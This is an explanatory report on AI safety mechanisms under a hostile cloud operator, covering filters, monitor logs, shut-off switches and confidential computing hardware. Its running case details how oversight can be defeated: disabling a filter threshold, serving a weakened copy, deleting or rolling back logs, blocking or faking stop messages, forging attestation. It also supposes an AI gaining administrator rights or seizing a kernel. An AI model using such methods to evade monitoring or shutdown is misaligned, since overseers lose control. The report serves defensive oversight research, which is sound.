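# AI safety mechanisms when the host, hypervisor or cloud operator is hostile

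## Where AI safety mechanisms run and who administers the machines

An AI safety mechanism is a component that constrains or observes an AI system while it runs, such as a filter that blocks certain requests and answers, a monitor or log that records what the system does, an access check, or a shut-off switch. Nearly all such mechanisms are ordinary programs on ordinary servers, so whoever administers the server can read, change, pause or replace them. Computer security is mostly about keeping outsiders away from a machine whose administrator is on the defenders' side. This report covers the case where the administrator is the adversary and someone else relies on the mechanism.

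The *operator* is whoever administers the machine that software runs on, such as a cloud provider, a data centre or a company with its own server room. The *overseer* is whoever relies on the safety mechanism working, often without ever having been near the machine. Overseers include model developers, auditors, regulators and treaty inspectors.

### The layers of a server

Software on a server runs in layers, and each layer controls the one above it by loading it and supplying its memory, files and network connections.

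When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from read-only memory, which loads the firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's specific hardware. The firmware prepares the memory and attached devices, then starts the bootloader, which finds and starts the core of the operating system (the kernel). Because firmware determines which operating system runs, altered firmware can start an altered one. The report cites LoJax, malware that researchers discovered in 2018. It lived in the firmware, survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and stayed invisible to virus scanners that ran in the kernel.

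Most servers also contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the machine remotely. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), it works separately from the operating system and the main firmware, even when the server is shut down. NSA (2023) warns that someone who abuses it can switch off security features such as Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on boot software, and can manipulate data on any attached disk. This does not require unusual access, since Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022), written for the buyers of its servers, lists firmware upgrades and remote debugging of the operating system among everyday maintenance tasks.

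The *host* is the physical machine together with the firmware, hypervisor and system software under the operator's control. The host's operating system and the hypervisor run above the firmware, and the hypervisor creates and runs virtual machines. A virtual machine, or *guest*, behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, but its memory is a portion of the host's memory allotted by the hypervisor. *Confidential Guest Support*, part of the documentation for the widely used hypervisor QEMU, states that hypervisors traditionally "have complete access to a guest's memory and other state". They can also pause a guest, copy it, move it to another machine, or return it to an earlier saved state. These capabilities are among the attractions of virtualisation, and cloud providers depend on them.

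The guest's kernel has the same sort of power over everything that runs inside the guest. It can read any application's memory and change any file. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually administers this layer, while the operator controls all the layers underneath.

Applications sit at the top of the stack and have the least privilege. The software that serves an AI model is an application, as are its filter and monitor in most designs. An application can check whether its own files are intact, but it relies on the guest's kernel to read them from a disk that the hypervisor provides. The check is therefore only as reliable as the layers below it. GPUs, which do most of a large model's arithmetic, have their own memory and firmware, but the operator still controls them because it installs and configures them too.

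### The parties

A model developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that training produces. A deployer offers the resulting system to users. The operator runs the machines. Chip vendors such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design the processors and can build in keys that a chip uses to sign a statement of what it is running (attestation). The overseer may be any of these parties or another party.

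Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers only three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. It distinguishes renting out virtual machines, GPUs, storage and networks, on which the model owner builds a service, from selling access to a model that the provider serves itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI. In the second arrangement, the provider also runs software that the model owner would otherwise have run, quite possibly including the filter.

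NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a design document for serving one company's model on another company's infrastructure, divides the work among seven parties and sets out what each controls. The platform operator controls the most: the machines, firmware, GPU mode, networking, storage, monitoring, incident response and change control. Neither scheme includes an outside overseer. Both grew out of commercial confidentiality, where the concern is that someone will see more than they should. An overseer's main concern is that the machine is running software other than what its operator or deployer declared. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds an auditor who requests the same proof from the hardware that a user would.

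One organisation often holds several of these distinct roles. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers for its own staff is the operator, deployer and user. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* describes a platform operator that runs an environment the customer controls. In that arrangement, the developer's weights sit on machines belonging to the people whose use of the model the developer may want to limit.

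Amazon's position is more complicated. It rents out machines and serves other companies' models. Along with Google, Microsoft and the chip vendor NVIDIA, it was also a partner using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for defensive security work, according to an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon may also have informally advised the regulator, a claim that Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* attributes to a single source. Amazon did not confirm any conversation with officials, though its spokesperson said governments often seek its advice on security risks.

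Even where the companies are separate, it can be unclear who counts as having access. Habryka debated this with Anthropic staff in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its public safety commitments) then in force excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic promised to withstand. Habryka took the term to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people at Anthropic, and thought that Anthropic's broader reading, which could include cloud providers' staff, would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Anthropic staff replied that far fewer than thousands of people at partner companies had *authorised* access to the weights. Habryka answered that what mattered was how many people could reach the machines.

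Habryka's argument was about theft, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy, but his distinction is also the right one for safety mechanisms. Someone at a cloud provider can have the technical ability to edit a customer's filter without having permission to do so.

### A running case

Suppose a developer has trained a language model that can use tools, meaning it can request that outside programs run, for instance to search files, send an email or execute code. The developer is also the deployer, and rents GPU servers from a cloud provider, the operator. Each server runs one guest containing the weights, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on a prompt to produce an output) and three safety mechanisms.

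- **The filter** scores every prompt and every answer from 0 to 1 for danger, and blocks anything above 0.8. The threshold sits in a settings file.
- **The monitor** records every tool call, with its time and contents, in a log file on the guest's disk. The developer's safety team reads the log weekly, and an outside auditor reads it every few months.
- **The shut-off switch** is a small program in the guest that waits for a "stop" message from the developer's offices and then ends the inference engine. If no message comes, the model keeps running.

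Developers sometimes withdraw models after release. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by saying it would disable access to both models worldwide, Arab News reported. Such a withdrawal works if the machines serving the model execute the developer's commands.

The developer assumes that the filter running is the one it installed, with the settings it chose. An administrator at the cloud provider could announce maintenance, shut down the guest, attach its virtual disk to another machine, change the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 1.1 in the settings file, and restart the guest. The filter would still answer health checks and compute a score for each message, but no score could reach the threshold, so it would block nothing. The developer would notice if it sent forbidden prompts as a test. A more careful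 administrator could therefore leave the original guest unchanged, weaken a copy, and send ordinary users to the copy while the developer's tests go to the original. Gloria Z raises a similar problem even for well-protected designs, in which the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring.

The safety team assumes that the monitor log it reads on Friday contains every line written since Monday. But the administrator can pause the guest, open its disk, delete the lines that record an embarrassing tool call, and resume the guest. The administrator can also restore Monday's saved copy of the whole disk, which is cruder but requires no editing and leaves a genuine log with four days of entries missing. Locking the administrator out of the guest's accounts would prevent neither attack, because both happen below the guest's operating system.

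The shut-off switch works only if the developer's message reaches the model. The host's administrator can block that message with one firewall rule that discards all traffic from the developer's control address. The model then keeps serving customers, and the developer sees only that its message got no reply, which could also result from a network fault. If the message does get through and shuts the model down, the operator can restart the guest from a copy saved earlier.

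The off switch is an unusual case because the operator already has more effective ways to stop the workload. The operator can delete it, block its network access or refuse to run it, and NVIDIA lists these as powers that its protections leave in place. But the developer cannot make the operator use them.

A technician at a large cloud provider cannot necessarily do all this unobserved. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a pattern already common at big technology companies, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a reason. Amazon has gone further with its Nitro servers, which are designed to rule out operator access entirely. Such measures protect well against one dishonest employee but much less well against a dishonest employer, who designed the approval system and can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic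 concede that outsiders can find it hard to verify such restrictions, though a third party did examine Nitro's.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Cryptography is the natural remedy to reach for, and the rest of the subject depends on three of its tools.

A *hash* is a fixed-length value *H(m)*, say 256 bits, that a public function *H* computes from a file *m* of any size. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Changing one character of the filter's settings file changes its hash. Bartock and colleagues call the hash of a program or configuration file a *measurement* when it is taken for comparison with an expected value. In the running case, if a program in the guest computes and reports the hash, the administrator can alter that program to keep reporting the old value.

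A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give anyone the matching public key. The private key turns a message (in practice its hash) into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to the message. The developer can sign its stop message so that nobody else can switch the model off with a forged one, but the signature doesn't ensure that the message arrives. A valid signature also doesn't establish that the signed data is true, complete or recent. If the monitor signs each line of the log, Monday's lines still have valid signatures on Friday. The monitor's private key is also in the guest's memory, where the hypervisor can read it and then sign whatever the administrator likes.

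*Encryption* makes data unreadable without a key, but the protection depends on where the data is. Encryption *at rest* protects data on a disk. It would have stopped the administrator from opening the settings file directly, but a running guest keeps the disk key in memory, where the administrator can read it. Encryption *in transit* protects data crossing a network, such as a user's prompt on its way from a laptop to the guest, which then decrypts it.

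Data *in use* is data that a processor is working on. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's processors, points out that neither of the usual measures protects it. Cohere, which develops and hosts language models, acknowledges in its *Security Model* that in conventional hosting the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". A model normally has to multiply unencrypted inputs by unencrypted weights. Some methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed it needs. It is also possible to prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an output, but according to Gloria Z this slows inference by several orders of magnitude. Chip vendors have taken an approach with less overhead, the trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated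 region whose contents the host's own software is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

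## What a hostile operator can do, and who it might be

The administrator in the running case defeated all three safety mechanisms with everyday tools, and some operators can do far more. Whether a defence holds depends on how much of the machine the operator controls and what they are trying to achieve.

### Five aims

An operator who wants to defeat a safety mechanism may try to read secret data, such as users' prompts, the filter itself or, if the monitor signs its log, the signing key. The filter can be more useful than the prompts because an operator with a private copy can reword a forbidden request until it scores below the 0.8 threshold.

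To *alter* is to change code, settings or data, as with the edited threshold. An operator can also alter a mechanism's input. If the operator sends the filter a harmless prompt in place of the real one, the filter's score will be correct for the harmless prompt but won't apply to the real one.

To *replay* data is to present a genuine but outdated copy of it, such as Monday's disk on Friday. A successful replay of a whole system or log is a *rollback*. *Freshness* is the assurance that data read back is the latest version written, which protects against replay.

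The operator can *omit* activity by deleting lines from the log, or by running a second guest with no monitor and not reporting it. The matching assurance is *completeness*, meaning that the reports cover everything that ran. Gloria Z treats completeness as separate from accuracy, and says it fails when chips go undeclared or when declared chips do some undeclared work.

To *stall* is to delay or prevent something, whether the stop message, the delivery of a log or the running of the guest itself.

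Security engineers often speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which correspond roughly to protection against reading, altering and stalling. Replay and omission don't fit neatly into these categories, because an operator can resend old messages or withhold new ones, and everything the overseer receives can still be authentic. Logs are especially vulnerable to both.

### Four levels of power

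The lowest level is *ordinary administrator tools*, meaning the management console and the commands that come with the virtualisation software. An operator with these can start, pause, copy, restore and delete guests, attach their disks to other machines and set firewall rules. It can do only what the tools allow, and the tools often keep records that colleagues might read.

An operator with *control of the hypervisor and firmware* can replace that software with its own version. It can then change individual bytes of an ordinary guest's memory while the guest runs. It also supplies most of what the guest receives from outside, including the time of day. The monitor in the running case stamps each tool call with the time, so a host that supplies a false time could misdate the log's entries without editing the log.

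An operator with *physical access* can also attach equipment to the memory or to the wires between components, and can add, remove or swap whole machines.

The highest level is *influence over the chip vendor or its keys*. Attestation relies on a key inside the chip and on the vendor's certificate for that key. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds such a key, or can get one certified, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip.

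*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, divides attackers in a similar way. It combines the two lower levels into a "malicious admin" and adds a weaker attacker who only rents another virtual machine on the same host. Its physical attacker can read and write memory "without any restriction" and, in the most sophisticated cases, extract secrets from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

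A provider that owns its data centres normally holds all three lower levels, but others may not. A technician who replaces failed disks may have no administrator password, and a government that has obtained a vendor's keys may have no physical access to the server.

The table applies the four levels to the running case. An operator who controls the hypervisor can defeat all three mechanisms on an ordinary guest, so more power would add little. The two lower rows therefore assume that the developer has moved the guest into a TEE and checks its attestation.

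| Operator's power | Filter | Monitor and its log | Shut-off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator tools | Raises the threshold on the detached disk, or sends users to a weakened copy | Deletes lines from the disk, or restores Monday's copy | Blocks the stop message, or restarts the guest from a saved copy |
| Hypervisor and firmware | Changes the threshold in running memory, and changes it back before a test | Drops lines before they reach the disk, misdates them, or steals the signing key and signs a rewritten log | Patches the switch so that it confirms the stop while the model keeps running |
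| Physical access, guest in a TEE | Extracts attestation keys and passes off an unfiltered guest as the approved one | Extracts the log's signing key and signs a rewritten log | Unplugs the network cable, or sends a false confirmation from a counterfeit guest |
| Vendor's keys, guest in a TEE | Forges a valid report for a guest with no filter | Forges a valid report for a monitor that skips chosen lines | Forges a valid report for a switch that ignores the stop message |

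A TEE is supposed to prevent most of the filter and log failures in the upper two rows. It can't prevent an operator from blocking a stop message, so the easiest attack on the switch works at every level.

The attacks in the table also differ in how much evidence they leave. Editing a detached disk requires a restart, which the developer can detect from the guest's short uptime. Patching running memory leaves no such trace. If the operator forges reports, the developer's own checks pass, so checking more often doesn't help.

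### Who might hold these powers

The usual example of a hostile operator is a rogue employee, whose job determines their level of access. Support staff may have console access, hypervisor engineers can change the software, and data-centre staff can reach the hardware. The employer is still honest, so the company can help catch them. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter physical tampering in normal circumstances. Approval rules similarly deter misuse of remote access.

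An intruder with stolen credentials can do whatever the stolen account allows, which rarely includes physical access to the machine. The intruder also has to avoid being noticed by the operator's staff, so restarting hundreds of guests would be risky. Another kind of intruder is a customer who breaks out of their own virtual machine, which may give them administrator privileges on the host, according to ANSSI. In both cases the company can be honestly mistaken when it assures its customers that nobody has tampered with their guests.

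A provider compelled by a government is harder to defend against because the company itself gives the order, so its approval rules no longer help. A government might also compel the chip vendor. ANSSI puts attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers" in the same category as a dishonest manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable for treaties.

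The deployer may itself be the party under oversight. A company that runs a model on its own servers has the three lower levels from the start, and can prepare the machines before any inspector arrives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside data centres to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. It also suggests joint monitoring of everything that passes through the gates, which has a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty.

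An AI system that had obtained administrator rights would have the same powers over the host as a human intruder with those rights.

### Protection from the operator, and oversight of the operator

Vendors developed *confidential computing*, the commercial use of TEEs, for a tenant who rents a machine and wants protection from its operator. The tenant chooses the software, knows what it should do, holds the keys to the data, and has no reason to help the operator.

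Oversight is often different, because the tenant and the operator may be working together or may be the same company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the company that runs a computing cluster the Prover. The Prover has to convince an auditing party, the Verifier, that the cluster ran no undeclared workloads, and there is no innocent customer who would want to stop the Prover from tampering with the machines.

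Suppose the developer and the cloud provider in the running case both want to hide an embarrassing tool call from the outside auditor. They can remove the auditor's protection without breaking the TEE. The developer can install a monitor in the TEE that never records that type of call. The hardware then protects the defective monitor from interference, and its attestation correctly identifies the monitor's code. The developer can also give the provider the disk keys and the signing key.

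The overseer therefore has to examine the code as well as confirm that it is running, whereas a tenant can start from code it wrote or chose. The overseer may also need to know about every chip in the building, not just the ones running a particular tenant's guest. A tenant who suspects its provider can switch to another, but an inspector has to deal with the operator that the treaty names.

Oversight is easier when a developer's weights run on a customer's servers. The customer is the potentially hostile operator, but the developer still writes the filter, builds the guest and controls the keys to the weights. This is close to the commercial case, and confidential computing suits it fairly well. The strength of an overseer's position depends largely on whether it, or someone it trusts, controls the code and the keys.

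The Prover, whose systems are being inspected, may also distrust the Verifier. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a Prover would want assurance that verification devices can't easily send its data to the Verifier. It would also want assurance that the Verifier can't easily send a message to many devices at once, since that might help with sabotage. An inspector's equipment therefore can't simply have full access, even where that would make inspection easier.

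Gloria Z still sees commercial products as the best starting point, since companies already pay to develop checks that an auditor could reuse. But a company gains little from making a product withstand a nation-state that has advance access to the data centre and leverage over the chip vendors. She expects the weak points to be neglected procedures, such as key revocations that nobody acts on or hash checks replaced with a test that checks nothing.

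*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could use TEEs to prove facts about a workload to a regulator without revealing the model, but says that doing this on AI chips still needs research. It also warns that security demonstrated against data-centre threats may not hold for devices outside data centres. Replacing an honest tenant with a colluding one changes the security assumptions at least as much as moving the device does.

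### What the published threat models include

A threat model states which attackers and attacks a system should withstand. For years, the Linux kernel's threat model assumed that the hardware, firmware and boot software were trustworthy. The main attackers were ordinary programs on the machine and outsiders who came in through a network, a USB port or a disk they had modified while the machine was off. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* adds a "potentially misbehaving host" for guests that run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The paper describes the host as a more powerful outside attacker, because the host sits on the same machine as the guest and controls the guest's communication with most of the hardware.

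Their model has two objectives. The guest should keep its private memory and processor registers secret and unmodified, and the host should not be able to gain privileges inside the guest's kernel. They list four ways in which a host might attack:

- It can change the guest's firmware, kernel or start-up settings before launch. The guest's owner should therefore distrust all of these until attestation has confirmed them.
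- It can read, change or replay data travelling between the guest and its disks or network.
- It can send malformed input that exploits a bug in the guest's kernel.
- It can send input that is well formed but harmful, such as a false time or predictable "random" numbers. The timing of an event can also be an attack.

This threat model covers reading, altering and replay. It excludes stalling, since the host controls processor time, memory and bandwidth and can withdraw them at any time. It doesn't mention omission, which is reasonable in a document about defending a single guest, because a kernel cannot detect an unmonitored guest running beside it.

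NVIDIA's threat model covers a whole service. The design is meant to stop a host administrator from reading the guest's memory, taking unencrypted weights from a disk, extracting keys, or attaching ordinary debugging tools. But the platform operator "stays trusted for availability". NVIDIA also trusts it to launch the guest correctly, and relies on attestation to catch a bad launch before the keys to the weights are released.

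NVIDIA also excludes protection against three threats that matter for oversight: a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference software, and a corrupt administrator of the service that checks attestations and releases keys. The design relies on the application developer to implement logging. These choices are sensible in a contract between two businesses, but an overseer who suspects the developer has to find assurance elsewhere.

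The documents differ on *side channels*, which leak information indirectly, such as through the timing of operations or the pattern of memory accesses. Reshetova and Bilbao include them in the attack surface exposed to the host, while NVIDIA excludes them from what it protects against. A guest's kernel can try to limit what it leaks, but ANSSI points out that fixing some leaks requires hardware changes, and that vendors exclude several known techniques from their threat models.

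NVIDIA's protection also doesn't cover physical attacks. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors generally exclude them, and their security depends on an honest manufacturer and supply chain. The agency contrasts these limits with sales material that promises the same protection as a machine on the customer's own premises, which would have to include resistance to physical attack. Vendors' security guarantees therefore cover at most the lower two of the four levels of power.

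ANSSI calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the "core value proposition" of confidential computing, but concludes that the technology "is not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still recommends that customers turn it on where they can, because it makes some attacks harder. ANSSI's conclusion doesn't quite contradict NVIDIA's claim. NVIDIA says only that privileged staff shouldn't see weights or memory "through normal platform control", and an administrator who exploits a flaw in the processor has gone beyond normal control.

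ANSSI advises customers who fear their provider to switch to one they trust or use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled place. That is good advice for a tenant, but an overseer can't follow it when the suspect is the company that owns the hardware. If that company moves from a cloud provider to its own building, it gains physical access it didn't have before.

### Is it realistic to distrust the host?

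Some experienced engineers think this way of defining the adversary is a mistake. In January 2023 Reshetova, who works at Intel, asked fellow kernel developers how they should review a threat model in which the guest no longer trusts the hypervisor. In the thread *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, Kroah-Hartman (2023) called it "a very funny threat model". He argued that a hypervisor has so many other ways to interfere with a guest that it was unclear how realistic such distrust could be. He also disliked the term "hardening", because kernel developers had spent years fixing bugs triggered by faulty devices and he saw this work as no different.

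In reply, Gilbert (2023) conceded that early versions had been easy to defeat. Newer AMD and Intel designs encrypt the guest's registers as well as its memory, and they limit how the host can rearrange that memory or interrupt the guest. He would trust the physical processor if it could prove it was genuine. He would not trust the host to keep the guest running, and was content for the guest to stop if something went wrong. That works for the running case if the filter, monitor and model share one guest, because a crash then stops the model too, but it works badly if the monitor has its own guest and the model keeps running without it.

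Rödel (2023) accepted that a hypervisor has many ways to interfere, and described a plan to reduce them. Developers would move the hypervisor's functions into the guest or the hardware wherever possible, until the guest depended on the host for little more than processor time. Virtual disks and network cards would have to stay with the hypervisor for the foreseeable future, so the guest's drivers for them needed to withstand hostile input. Even supporters differed on how much hostility to expect. Berrangé, another participant, thought a guest would keep secrets from the hypervisor but would generally still rely on the virtual devices to work properly.

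The host's remaining control is partly a commercial choice. Reshetova explained that cloud providers need to balance load and enforce limits on their machines. She knew of none that would buy hardware that removed those powers, so nobody makes it. Better chips alone are unlikely to end the host's control.

The dispute resumed that spring when Reshetova and Bilbao submitted their document. In *Confidential computing intro and threat model*, Christopherson (2023) objected to "splattering" the phrase "malicious host" everywhere, since readers would conclude that the technology assumes a malicious cloud provider. He worked at Google, which sells confidential virtual machines. As he understood it, most users worry about the new ways attackers can get in when someone else manages the software and the building. His Google colleague Gonda (2023) was less concerned because he thought customers could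 tell a single malicious host from a malicious provider.

Reshetova answered that the case for distrusting the host never depended on the provider having bad intentions. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly and honestly for a security claim to hold. A cloud provider's software is large and bound to contain bugs, so removing it from that base leaves fewer places where a bug can expose a guest. In the review thread, she offered to soften the wording. The published document replaces "malicious" with "misbehaving" and states that a small trusted computing base is worth having even if the host is not intentionally malicious.

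This is a good answer for a commercial tenant, who benefits from a smaller trusted computing base even if every administrator is honest. It is less reassuring for an overseer. Closing a hole in a driver helps equally against accidents and attacks, but a buggy host is very unlikely to delete a single incriminating log line, or to start an unmonitored copy of a model and leave it out of the records. People do these things on purpose, and an overseer who suspects the operator has to plan for them.

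Christopherson also questioned whether size is the right measure. He bet that most security-conscious users would rather trust open-source software from a cloud provider than closed firmware from a chip vendor. Bottomley, another kernel developer, added that confidential guests usually contain some of the provider's code anyway, such as the firmware that starts them. He thought users should aim to run only code they trust, wherever it comes from. That depends on someone being able to inspect the code, but ANSSI found in 2025 that cloud providers often did not release this firmware for review.

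## Isolation: keeping the operator out of the guest's memory

A confidential virtual machine is a whole guest running inside a TEE. The operator still administers the machine, but the processor blocks the operator's software from reading or changing the data the guest is using. In the running example, this should stop the cloud provider's administrator from editing the filter's threshold in memory or copying the monitor's signing key.

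The two main server versions are AMD's SEV-SNP, released in 2020, and Intel's TDX, announced in 2021. They have similar aims, but SEV-SNP's parts are easier to understand one at a time.

### How SEV-SNP shuts out the hypervisor

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a small second processor in AMD server chips, the Secure Processor, which has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The Secure Processor generates a random key for each guest and loads it straight into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the chip and the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot access the connection that carries the key.

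Data stays unencrypted inside the chip so the cores can work on it. The memory controller encrypts data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. Each memory request carries a number that identifies the guest, which the controller uses to pick the key. A hypervisor that reads the page containing the filter's threshold therefore gets only ciphertext. The encryption also depends on the address, so an attacker can't usefully copy an encrypted block to another address.

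Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates each address the guest uses into a physical location in memory. By changing that table, it could make the guest read the wrong page. It could also save a copy of an encrypted page and put the old copy back later, and the page would still decrypt correctly. AMD's two earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against either attack.

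SEV-SNP adds the *Reverse Map Table*, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which guest owns the page, the guest address where the page belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever a guest uses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write to a page. The table is small, taking up about 4 GB on a machine with 1 TB of memory.

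Suppose the threshold is at guest address A, which corresponds to real page X. The hypervisor can't overwrite X, because the table lists the guest as its owner. It might instead try to substitute another page, Y:

1. The hypervisor assigns Y to the guest at address A. The instruction for doing this always marks the page as not yet accepted.
2. The hypervisor changes its translation table so that A leads to Y.
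3. The filter reads A. The processor finds the right owner and address but no acceptance, and raises an exception inside the guest.
4. The guest's kernel has already accepted a page at A, so the exception can only mean that the hypervisor has changed something. The kernel should shut the guest down.

The last step depends on the guest's software. If the kernel accepts the new page without checking it, the hypervisor can switch between X and Y at any time. The same check also detects an attempt to restore old contents, because the hypervisor would first have to reassign the page.

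The processor's registers, which hold the values it is currently using, need separate protection. Control passes constantly between guest and hypervisor, and an ordinary hypervisor can read and edit the guest's registers at each switch. It could change the filter's score just before the comparison with 0.8. Under SEV-SNP, the hardware encrypts the registers with the guest's key and saves them in a page that the hypervisor can't write to.

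The hypervisor used to read the guest's registers to find out what the guest needed, but it no longer can. Instead, the processor first raises an exception inside the guest. The guest's kernel then copies only the necessary values into a shared, unencrypted page, hands control to the hypervisor, and checks the reply. The kernel can easily check some replies, such as a list of the processor's features, which it can compare with a list loaded at launch. It generally can't check data from a disk or network card in this way.

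The operator loads the guest's first code. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, points out that this initial image reaches the host unencrypted, so it shouldn't contain secrets. The hypervisor passes the image page by page to the Secure Processor, which adds each page to a running hash and stops accepting pages this way once the launch is complete. The final hash is the measurement used in attestation. The guest's owner can also sign the expected hash in advance, and the Secure Processor then aborts any launch that doesn't match. In the running example, the developer would keep the weights encrypted and send their decryption key only after attestation.

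SEV-SNP can also divide a guest into four privilege levels. Code at the top level can have memory that the guest's kernel can't read or alter. That makes the top level a promising place for a monitor, because an AI system that used its tools to take over the kernel still couldn't edit the monitor. But the hypervisor decides when each level runs, and could return to the kernel without running the top level. AMD's design lets an uncompromised kernel detect this through a flag that stays set until the top level has done its work, but it doesn't force a compromised kernel to call the monitor.

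### Where Intel TDX differs

TDX gives the Secure Processor's role to the TDX module, Intel software that runs on the main cores in a mode the hypervisor can't enter. The module maintains the translation table for the guest's private pages, and the hypervisor has to request each change, whereas AMD lets the hypervisor edit the table and checks the result.

Intel (2026) describes an ownership mark on every cache line, a 64-byte block of memory. If the host reads a line that belongs to a guest, it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. On AMD machines the host can read the ciphertext unless ciphertext hiding, a feature of newer machines, is switched on. According to Wilke, a host can still write to a line of a TDX guest's memory, but the guest's next attempt to use that line causes a fatal error. Overwriting the filter's threshold would therefore crash the guest without weakening the filter.

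Some Intel processors can also give each memory line a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that nobody can feasibly compute without a secret key. Intel's paper gives its length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another. With 28 bits, a forger has about one chance in 268 million of guessing the MAC. Wilke notes that a failed check permanently disables that memory location. The MAC takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so turning it on makes the machine somewhat less reliable.

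### Why the encryption lacks freshness

SEV-SNP and TDX both stop the host's software from replaying old memory, but neither can stop a device attached to the wires between the processor and the memory modules from doing so. Such a device can record an encrypted block and return it later, and the block will decrypt correctly because the key and address are the same. TDX's MAC doesn't help if the device replays the old MAC along with the old data, because the MAC covers the data and its address but not its version. Intel acknowledges that its standard memory encryption provides no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities.

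Intel's first TEE, SGX, did provide it. SGX appeared in 2015 and protected a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole guest. It gave every 64-byte block a version number *v* that went up with each write. Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024), in *Toleo*, give the check as

MAC = Hash*ₖ*(*v*, address, ciphertext)

where *k* is a secret key. An old block came with a MAC for an old version, so it failed.

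The version numbers are hard to store securely. Each one took 56 bits, or 7 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, so 1 TB of memory would need roughly 110 GB of version numbers, far too much to store inside a processor. They therefore have to be kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too.

SGX guarded against replay with a *Merkle tree*. Each node protects a group of version numbers or nodes below it, and the root, a single value at the top, stays inside the processor. To replay an old block, an attacker would also have to replay every node above it, including the root, which the attacker can't reach.

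The tree can slow memory reads, because reading one block may require checking every node between it and the root. If each node covers eight below it, a memory of *M* bytes needs about log₈(*M*/64) levels. That gives 7 levels for 128 MB and 13 for 28 TB, matching the maximum numbers of extra memory accesses that Dong and colleagues report. Keeping recently used version numbers inside the processor avoids some of these accesses, but they cite success rates of only 60–70%, which fall as the tree grows. Some programs that didn't fit in the protected memory ran five times slower because the system kept moving data in and out.

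The tree and the MACs also take up space, together equal to roughly 25% of the protected memory according to Wilke. *SecScale* (2024) gives a much lower estimate for the tree alone, about 8.3 GB to cover 512 GB, or 1.6%. This suggests that the extra memory traffic is the harder problem.

Intel capped SGX's protected memory at 256 MB, according to Wilke. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. When Intel redesigned SGX for servers in 2021, it raised the limit to 512 GB per processor but dropped the freshness guarantee. SEV-SNP and TDX also forgo freshness in order to protect more memory.

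Researchers are trying to reverse it. Dong and colleagues propose storing only the version numbers in a sealed memory package whose internal wiring an attacker can't reach without destroying it. They estimate that, with the numbers compressed, one 168 GB package could protect 28 TB with a slowdown of about 2%. Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) also report an overhead of about 2%, for a scheme that uses part of the error-correction memory to add integrity. But integrity checks detect altered data, so they would miss a replayed block, which is unaltered.

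Neither proposal is a product, and AMD doesn't treat the gap as a defect. After researchers used a device on the memory wires to get at encrypted data, AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

### Extending the boundary to GPUs

A model's weights are in GPU memory most of the time, so protecting the guest alone would leave them exposed. The processor's SEV-SNP protections block devices from a guest's private memory, so the guest usually copies data into a shared buffer for the device to read. Because the host can also read the buffer, the guest has to encrypt anything sensitive first, and a GPU in confidential mode decrypts it on arrival.

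Newer AMD systems support a more direct method, called Trusted I/O. The device first proves its identity and firmware version to the guest. The two then communicate over an encrypted link, and the hardware lets the device read and write the guest's private memory. This removes the extra copying, but the server, the device and the guest's software must all support it.

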